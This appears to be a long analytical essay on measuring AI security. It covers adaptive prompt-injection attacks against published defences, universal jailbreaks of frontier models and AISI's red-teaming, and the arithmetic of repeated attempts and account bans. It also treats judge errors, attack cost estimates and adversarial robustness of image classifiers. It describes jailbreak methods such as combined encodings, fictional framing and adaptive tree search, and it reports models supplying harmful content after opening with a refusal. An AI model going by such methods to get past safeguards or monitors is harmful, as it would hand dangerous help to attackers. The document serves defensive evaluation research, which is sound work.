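Most individual submissions failed. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. The attackers still reached their goal, though MELON looks strong by this measure. With other defences, submissions succeeded more often than without them. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. That probably doesn't mean Spotlighting weakened the model, since people of different skill may have put different amounts of effort into the two challenges.

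The search program and the participants attacked 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the program had a single run. If every run had a 69% chance in every scenario, at least one of two independent runs would succeed in about 90% of scenarios, and at least one of three in about 97%. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

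Human testing found attacks that one automated search missed, though a single expert did only slightly better than the program. In research on image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs found attacks far more reliably than people did.

### The record in image classification

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine image-classifier papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without offering a proof. Attackers of image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows how the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, which stopped the standard attacks, but images that could fool the classifier still existed.

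Suppose a defence cleans up an image $x$ with a function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$. If $g$ changes in abrupt jumps, the gradient of $f(g(x))$ may not exist. But the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, so an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step had no effect:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here $\nabla$ means the gradient and $z$ is the cleaned image. The approximation is slightly wrong at each step but good enough to guide a search. With this and two related techniques, Athalye and colleagues fully defeated six of the seven defences that hid gradients and partly defeated the seventh. The two other defences both used adversarial training. One still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly, and the new attacks did not invalidate its developers' claims.

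The same paper lists signs that a test is faulty. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, because he can replace the whole picture. If the measured success rate stays below 100%, the attack is faulty and the score is little evidence of how well the defence works. Another sign is that random guessing finds a harmful change that a gradient attack misses.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, and within two years this practice was nearly universal. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then examined 13 new defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive test, but the new attacks got past every defence. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack designed to break a different one. The new attacks were simpler than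 those in the original papers, but no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the developers before submitting their paper, one team did not reply and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially chosen, so the 13 were not just the easiest targets. Nasr and colleagues picked their 12 for variety, so the failure rate among them can't be generalised to all LLM defences. The image defences that have survived adaptive testing still have serious limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly and does not carry over to other kinds of attack, while proven guarantees typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

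### What a failed attack shows

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed. The defence may still be useful if it stops most attackers. But if an attack succeeds in more than 90% of scenarios, the defence offers little protection against that kind of attacker.

How much a failed attack shows depends on whether the attack would have worked on a weak defence. Suppose $w$ is the probability, before the test, that a defence is weak, and $q$ is the probability that the test would expose a weak defence. If strong defences always pass, the probability that a defence is weak despite passing is

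$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{w(1-q)}{w(1-q) + (1-w)}$$

So many defences have been broken that it is reasonable to start with a high $w$, such as 0.9. If a test exposes only one weak defence in ten, passing it lowers the probability of weakness from 90% to 89%. Passing a test that exposes nine in ten lowers it to 47%. So passing a fixed set of old attacks should barely change the estimate, and even passing a demanding test leaves plenty of doubt.

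In practice nobody knows $q$, but a tester can roughly estimate it by running the same attack on systems already known to be weak. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, shows good practice. It tested the defence with an adaptive attack program, but in most settings the program received no reward and so had nothing to learn from. The paper reports that the defence's robustness to adaptive attackers "remains an open question" and does not count the failed attack as a success.

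A model that withstands weaker attackers can also fail against a stronger one. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon without its external defences. The model resisted weaker automated attackers in all 100 scenarios. It resisted the strongest attacker in 87, and in only 66 when that attacker had about twice as many attempts.

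### Were the attackers too strong?

A developer might object that few real attackers have so much help. Someone who plants text on a website does not normally see a filter's confidence score, and a provider may notice hundreds of suspicious queries. Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether the defences work, and they leave the question of what resources an attacker needs to break them to future research.

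Their own data weaken the part of the objection about queries. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. It usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. An attacker who can buy the same product can make that many attempts on his own account before planting anything.

The objection about feedback is stronger. Participants in the competition had no confidence scores and still beat every challenge, but they could watch the agent reason, which an outsider often cannot. The results therefore show what an informed attacker can do with a close copy of the system, but not how often a planted web page would succeed against a stranger's agent.

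GPT-5 Mini also resisted attacks better than the other models, with attack success rates between 47% and 81%. Nasr and colleagues predict that running several searches in parallel would break it too.

A further objection is that the researchers mostly tested each defence alone, while developers use several layers. They reply that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, and that adding more filters does not solve the problem. Tests that added a second defence to MetaSecAlign give some idea of the effect. Adding PIGuard reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 64%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 38%. Adding Spotlighting did not reduce the attack success rate.

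This evidence covers simple combinations of published defences, so it doesn't show that a company's whole system, with classifiers trained for one category of harm, account monitoring and staff who repair weaknesses, would fail as easily. Anthropic's classifiers withstood far longer human attacks, though on a narrower range of requests. Nasr and colleagues also left out most defences that restrict an agent's actions, because the attack could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. In a small test, one such defence, Progent, held up against a single hand-written adaptive attack (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*).

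### Defences published since

The developers of the 12 defences do not appear to have published a rebuttal. Later researchers have reproduced the failure of MetaSecAlign with other attack programs. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that a trained attacker succeeded on 94.0% of examples against MetaSecAlign and 97.9% against the undefended model. In *SecPO* (2026), three adaptive attacks succeeded between 85% and 95% of the time.

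Both papers propose replacements that did much better in the same tests. The trained attacker's success rate fell to 9.0% against SecOPD. After adversarial training with SecPO, the three attacks succeeded between 7% and 12% of the time against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the model's average score on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

He and colleagues tried to correct the mistake they had identified. Their defence, RETA, trains an agent to reason after each piece of untrusted text about whether its next action follows from the user's request. They rewarded the program that generated the training attacks for variety as well as success, because a program rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two models were 2.9% and 3.8%.

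These results suggest that training can do more against adaptive attackers than the 2025 defences did. But they come from the developers' own tests, and the 13 image defences of 2020 had mostly passed tests of that kind too. Tests by independent attackers would provide better evidence, particularly if they designed new attacks for each defence. Even in the developers' tests, two of the attacks on SecPO succeeded in about one case in eight when allowed up to 800 attempts.

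*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such code is harder to write for a rule against helping with a cyberattack, because the developer can't specify the forbidden output in advance as exactly as a secret.

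## What does a benchmark score say about an attacker who keeps trying?

Two groups ran very different tests on the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, so their results are probably both right, even though they seem to contradict each other. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,500 jailbreaks on the model for the research organisation FAR.AI, and none was universal. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the model's launch, often within hours.

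### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combines them. For example, one technique might supply a fictional setting, another might encode the text, and a third might add a prewritten follow-up message. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

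They tested these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four of the eight, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

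| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

A little expertise made a combination far more likely to be universal. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak domains as the random search, but more efficiently. Grok 4.5 was better protected than its predecessor, Grok 4.3, in biology, where the number of the expert's combinations that were universal fell from ten to zero, but it did no better in the other four domains.

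Timm and colleagues use the test to define a "Minimal Standard", which a model meets if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably produces usable help in the five domains. A developer whose model fails has neglected defences that its competitors have already described and deployed. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, because the standard covers only static attacks. Running adaptive attacks for every combination and request would have cost too much.

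### AISI's tests of the same model

| | Timm and colleagues | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Week of 13 July, after the launch | Several rounds up to the launch |
| Access | The ordinary programming interface | Also the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier verdicts |
| Attack | 1,500 combinations fixed in advance | Experts developing new jailbreaks, often within hours |
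| Domain | Five, including cyber | Cyber |
| Success | Usable answers to at least 75% of a domain's requests | Universal jailbreaks, some of which worked throughout long agent tasks |

AISI's access gave it an advantage, because such feedback makes it easier to improve the next attempt. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not see any of this feedback, so an outsider of equal skill would probably need longer.

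OpenAI also worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak that AISI reported, so those jailbreaks may no longer have worked when Timm and colleagues ran their test. However, AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. I would use the leaderboard to predict how well an attacker would do with published techniques, and AISI's result to predict how well a skilled team would do by developing its own.

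The same contrast appeared with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including over several turns with an agent.

OpenAI, the developer of the later GPT-6 Astra, describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks, and cites its own offline tests and a programme of internal and external attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI has also tested Astra's hacking ability, but with the cyber safeguards switched off. Astra broke into a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This result shows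 what an attacker could do with a jailbroken Astra, but it doesn't measure how hard a jailbreak would be to find.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models

The two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of adaptation. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Franco attacked three Anthropic models with requests from a single list of 7,826, ranging from insults to malware.

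The fixed attacks disguised each request in six ways, such as encoding it or splitting it up. A persuasion attack reworded the request once, without using any reply from the target. In the two adaptive attacks, an uncensored open model used the target's replies to rewrite its prompts. One refined prompts step by step, while the other, a tree search, branched into several versions at each step and kept the most promising. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

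| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-off persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Step-by-step rewriting (incomplete runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Tree search looks fifty times as effective as the fixed disguises against Opus 4.8, but each attempt at tree search is a whole search with many prompts, while each attempt with a disguise is a single prompt. Every request was tried with all six disguises. If each of the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 involved a different request, the disguises together broke 1.0% of requests. That is the most they could have broken, and tree search broke 8.5%, at least eight times as many. For Fable 5, the disguises broke at most 0.2% and tree search broke 5.0%. Adaptive search is still far stronger, though some of its lead must come from using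 more prompts.

Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, especially against one-off persuasion. Franco used a newer attacking model against it, so he cannot say how much of the decline is due to Fable 5.1 itself. He considers the evidence for a decline stronger than the evidence for its size.

These figures are compatible with FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5. Franco counted every harmful answer, including 620 from Fable 5, whereas FAR.AI listed a jailbreak only if it worked on three-quarters of a whole domain. Under tree search, Fable 5 complied with only 0.6% of the cybersecurity requests, and its weaknesses were mostly in other areas, such as misinformation. Franco warns that, with millions of interactions a day, success rates like these would steadily produce harmful output. But the rates apply only to requests made as part of an attack, and his study doesn't measure how common those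 are.

### The arithmetic of repetition

An attacker who adapts usually gets more tries too, and repetition alone can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

because $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that they all fail. When $p$ is 1%, ten tries succeed with a probability of about 10%, 100 tries with 63%, and 500 tries with more than 99%. A model with a 1% attack success rate per attempt is therefore quite safe from someone who tries once and not at all safe from someone who writes a program to try 500 times.

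AISI's early results show that attackers used to need only a few tries. In May 2024 it tested four leading chatbots with simple attacks, each repeated five times, and got harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. If each try is independent and has a 37% chance of success, five tries have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

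The formula also helps in judging studies of adaptive attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios involving prompt injection and manipulation. Only 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first message. When the attacker could read each reply and try again for up to 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded.

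Adaptation may not explain the whole increase, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, close to the middle of that range. Adaptation may have added little if the true first-round rate was near 1%, but it caused most of the increase if that rate was far lower. A control in which the attacker made 15 unrelated first attempts would separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition.

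Their other findings don't depend on that question. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss most of the attacks that work. Attackers had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. The samples were small, at about 15 games per model and scenario. Even so, the 60% matters more than the average when an attacker can choose the scenario.

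The same arithmetic works backwards, to show how much a clean result leaves open. If $n$ independent tries all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that

$$p < 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

None of the 1,000 random combinations FAR.AI tested was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol, so as many as 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal. The true rate may well be zero, but if it were 0.3%, the pool of more than 100 million combinations would contain more than 300,000 working jailbreaks, and an attacker who tried 1,000 new combinations at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

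### Why real tries are not independent

Some requests are much harder to get answered than others, so repetition is less effective than the formula implies. Suppose half of a set of requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 tries at each request the attacker has answers to 43% of them, not the 63% the formula gives, and can never get beyond 50%.

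If difficulty varies more smoothly, with many requests having a success rate close to zero, the result can be a power law. The share of requests still unbroken after $k$ tries is then roughly

$$U_k \approx C\,k^{-a}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $a$ is smaller when more of the requests are very hard. Take $a = 0.3$, and suppose 80% of requests remain unbroken after ten tries. About 40% remain after 100 tries and 20% after 1,000, because each tenfold increase halves the remainder. If every request had the same success rate, a model with 80% unbroken after ten tries would have 11% left after 100 and practically none after 1,000.

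A power law lets testers extrapolate from a few hundred tries to many thousands, more than they could practically run. It also means that the attacker's progress slows but never stops. But the extrapolation holds only if nothing changes along the way, and a new technique or a repaired weakness would invalidate it.

In Franco's data, just over half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at the first of three steps, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third. This pattern fits a mixture of easy and hard requests, but it would also appear if the searches ran out of new attacks to try.

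Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal raises $p$ with every try, and one who finds a universal jailbreak raises it to 75% or more for every later request in that domain. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity for much the same reason as Anthropic did with weapons, which is that a serious attack takes many steps. In cybersecurity, it takes dozens or hundreds of turns with the model.

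Providers can also cut tries short. OpenAI may review accounts that repeatedly ask for prohibited help, then restrict, suspend or ban them. Suppose that after each failed try the provider closes the account with probability $b$. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{p}{p+b-pb}$$

With $p$ at 1% and $b$ at 5%, this comes to about 17%, however patient the attacker is. Having ten accounts would raise it to about 84%, so how well bans work depends on how hard it is to open another account. Bans also don't stop an attacker from practising on an open-weight model or switching to a company with weaker safeguards, which is what Timm and colleagues fear most.

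### Errors in the scoring

All of these calculations depend on being able to tell a successful attack from a failed one. Timm and colleagues had an AI model score each response for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, then compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The model wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

The missed successes make weak models look better than they are. At that average miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would be recorded as working on only about 76% of them, barely enough to count as universal. The miss rate in the full test may be higher, because two-thirds of the checked responses came from a sample balanced between apparent successes and apparent failures, and failures were more common in the full test. The missed successes don't seem to explain the gap between companies,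 because people also checked 200 randomly chosen responses from GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 and found no successful jailbreaks.

False alarms matter more as the number of tries grows. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 100 failed attacks will produce at least one false success about 90% of the time. A tester who gives the attacker 100 tries and records whether any succeeded could find that nearly every model fails, including one that never gave a harmful answer. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its own jailbreak tests. It expects scores to vary more when the attacker has a large budget, because both the model and the automated grader then have to withstand every attack.

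Franco's panel of five judges was meant to catch false alarms. In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel upheld only 15.5% of the successes that the attack program had recorded. But the most lenient judge rated 66.5% of the disputed answers as harmful, while the strictest rated 20.0% as harmful.

The ranking changes with the number of votes required to count an attack as successful. If one vote out of five is enough, Opus 4.8 looks slightly less robust than Fable 5.1, with attack success rates of 10.4% and 9.9%. If four votes are needed, Fable 5.1 looks clearly worse, at 8.2% compared with 5.8%. Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate under every rule. Franco also read a sample of the confirmed answers and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway. A judge that reads only the first lines will misclassify those answers. People have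 not yet checked a large sample of the panel's decisions.

### Refusals and useless answers

A model that never answers gets a perfect score on a jailbreak test. In Franco's comparison, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the prompts and Opus 4.8 to only 9%. When he counted only the prompts that drew an answer, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8, so nearly all of Fable 5's apparent advantage against that attack disappeared. One-off persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.1%).

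Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's resistance to tree search is a tendency not to engage. I think this undervalues refusal, since blocking a request protects the public whatever the reason for the block. The adjusted rates also don't compare the models on equal terms, because each model answered a different set of prompts. To judge whether Fable 5's resistance makes it less useful, readers would need the share of harmless requests that each model blocks, measured with the same settings.

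The opposite error is to count a useless answer as a success. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable detail but did not check whether it was correct. Some jailbreaks make a model less accurate, as happened in Anthropic's tests. But Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, and they advise developers not to rely on it.

For some kinds of misuse, testers can avoid the judge by measuring what the attacker accomplishes. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 processor to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then applied the best one to CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker initially completed 10.0%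 of the tasks, and none after further fixes. That last figure is a static result because it covers only one attack, which OpenAI had already studied and built defenses against.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Reporting how much effort a successful attack took avoids some of these problems. The attack success rate after ten tries is 100% both for a model that fails on the first try and for one that fails on the tenth, although the second took ten times the effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and compares such success rates unfavourably with the approach in classical computer security, where engineers ask how much work a break-in requires.

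Timm and colleagues estimate the cost in dollars. In simplified form,

$$\text{cost} \approx c \times m \times N$$

where $c$ is the price of one prompt, $m$ is the average number of prompts needed to test one candidate jailbreak, and $N$ is the number of candidates an attacker can expect to test before finding one that is universal. Their imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops those that fail more than half, and tests the survivors on about 100. They also adjust $N$ for near-duplicates, since ten small variations on one trick are harder to stumble upon than ten unrelated ones.

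The dollar figures depend on the assumptions. A chemical-weapons jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker $102 with the quick first check and $719 without it. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, while the technical report also gives an estimate of $206. The lower figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, and the higher one is the expected cost of finding the first. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the estimates are more useful for comparing models than as prices.

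Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, so their figure of over $14,000 is the least that a search like theirs would probably cost if one exists. They give the same minimum for biology on Grok 4.5, which suggests that it mainly reflects the size of their search. It also applies only to an attacker who draws random combinations from their toolkit, which AISI's experts did not do.

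Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computation instead of money. They plot the share of harmful requests that an attack has broken against the average computation it has used, then read off the point where it reaches 50%:

$$C_{0.5} = \min_k\big\{\bar{C}(k) : \hat{R}(k) \ge 0.5\big\}$$

Here $\hat{R}(k)$ is the share of requests broken within $k$ queries and $\bar{C}(k)$ is the average computation used by then. The tests covered small open models with up to 8 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model, an attack using ready-made templates succeeded on 94% of requests within ten queries, and one that rewrote its prompts after each reply succeeded on 97%. The template attack reached 50% with about 23 trillion operations, the rewriting attack with 39 trillion, and an attack that followed the model's gradients with about 400 trillion. Ranked by success rate alone, the template attack comes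 slightly below the rewriting attack, though most attackers would prefer it because it needs less computation.

This measure is also biased in favor of larger models. The gradient attack took 20 times as much computation against the model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so it takes roughly 14 times as much computation to run, and this may explain most of the increase rather than any greater resistance to attack. Under the template attack, the computation required rose less than threefold.

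When a company hosts the model, the amount of computation an attack uses is also a poor guide to its cost. The attacker buys access at the company's prices and may need rare skills to invent an attack that the safeguards don't already detect. Neither cost estimate includes the expert's time or the price of replacing a banned account, which are likely to be the largest expenses in attacking the best-defended models.

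## Does robustness carry over to inputs unlike those tested?

Success rates and price estimates describe only the requests and techniques that testers tried. Attackers and ordinary users send other inputs, so a good result is useful only as far as it carries over to inputs that the developer neither trained nor tested the system on. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can train a classifier to withstand exactly specified changes to an image and then test it on different changes.

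### Training against small changes

Under the usual limit of 8/255, a pixel with a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss within that limit:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the attacker searches for the change that maximises the loss, while the developer searches for the parameters that minimise it.

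Nobody can solve the attacker's part exactly, so training programs approximate it in small steps:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_S\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

The program uses the gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ to move every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\mathrm{proj}_S$ pulls back any pixel that has moved too far. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took ten steps of 2/255 for each training image, then adjusted the classifier to handle the altered images. They estimate that each round of this training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

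RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. An undefended classifier labels 94.78% of ordinary pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. A well-known adversarially trained classifier from 2018 gets 44.04% of the attacked pictures right, and one from October 2020 gets 65.87%. As of April 2026, the leader was still a 2024 classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues, which gets 73.71% of attacked pictures and 93.68% of ordinary ones right. The runner-up had scored 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, but an adaptive attack reduced that to 73.10%.

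Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust CIFAR-10 classifiers label between 82% and 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, while its undefended reference model gets 99.44%. The gap remained substantial when the robust classifiers were compared with undefended models of the same architecture.

To find out whether more computation would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data. For training pictures of perfect quality, their formula for the loss simplifies to

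$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{K^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $K$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A bigger model and more data shrink the first two terms towards zero, but $E$ remains. It corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% accuracy under attack. Matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

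Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best classifier had misclassified. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The attack had sometimes changed what a picture showed. Using the three people's answers and GPT-4's, the team classed 727 pictures as invalid because they showed no clear object or an object of the wrong class. Without those pictures, the classifier's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

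So part of the apparent failure is a fault in the test, but a gap of 17 points remains. The comparison also favors the humans, since the attack was designed to fool the classifier. The human figure comes from only three colleagues, which is a very small sample.

### Other kinds of change

*RobustBench* (2020) explains that the leaderboard's threat models match those developers used in training. Its scores therefore measure robustness to a kind of attack the developer expected. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested other kinds. They built attacks that add fog or snow, warp the picture, or alter it through image compression, and they let the attacker choose the most damaging version of each.

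For each attack $A$, they compared the classifier's accuracy with the best accuracy they could get by training against that very attack, at six strengths:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the strength of the attack, $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy of the classifier under test, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the accuracy of the specially trained one. A score of 100 means that the classifier under test does as well against the attack as the specially trained one. The table shows classifiers that Kang and colleagues trained against small pixel changes of increasing size, on photographs from 100 classes.

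| Largest pixel change in training (out of 255) | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Score against pixel changes | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild adversarial training carried over quite well, tripling the classifier's average score against attacks not used in training. But as the limit on the change to any one pixel during training rose from 4 to 16, the score that most researchers report kept rising while the score against unforeseen attacks fell. A developer who tested only pixel changes would therefore have chosen a classifier that was less robust to unforeseen attacks. Training with a limit on the total size of the change did better, with an average score of up to 50.7 against those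 attacks.

Training against several kinds of attack at once, the obvious remedy, can still leave a model vulnerable. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one kind of change must come at the expense of robustness to another. When they trained a classifier of handwritten digits against three kinds together, it got only 50% of attacked images right, partly because the training had hidden the gradients instead of removing the weakness.

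*MultiRobustBench* (2023) later tested 16 defended classifiers with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness across the attacks had improved, but against the worst of them every classifier did worse than random guessing. An attacker can cause this by steering a classifier towards wrong answers, which is impossible with random guesses.

### Differences that nobody designed

Photographs also differ for ordinary reasons, such as the camera, the lighting or the person who chose the subject. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes helps with these natural ones.

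A simple comparison of scores on new photographs would have misled them, because a classifier that is better in general will usually do better on new photographs too. They therefore plotted the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the new photographs for 78 standard classifiers, and asked whether other classifiers did better than that trend predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

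$\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted data, and $\beta$ is the trend's prediction. Taori and colleagues call $\rho$ effective robustness. They also report relative robustness, the change in a classifier's $\mathrm{acc}_2$ when a defence is added.

Suppose a classifier scores 80% on the standard test and 68% on new photographs, exactly as the trend predicts. With a defence, it scores 70% and 60%. The trend predicts 57% on new photographs for a classifier that scores 70% on the standard test, so effective robustness is +3 points. But accuracy on new photographs fell from 68% to 60%, so relative robustness is −8 points and the user is worse off.

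Robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to imitate the original test set, effective robustness had a correlation of −0.05 with resistance to adversarial changes and 0.24 with resistance to blur, noise and similar corruptions. People do about equally well on both sets of photographs, so the new set isn't simply harder.

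Adversarial training did help with neighbouring video frames, which people can barely tell apart. Effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another, but relative robustness was negative on both, as in the invented example. One adversarially trained classifier gained on both measures at recognising objects in paintings and sculptures. Only training on much larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best such model cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another model trained on about 300 times the usual data gained nothing.

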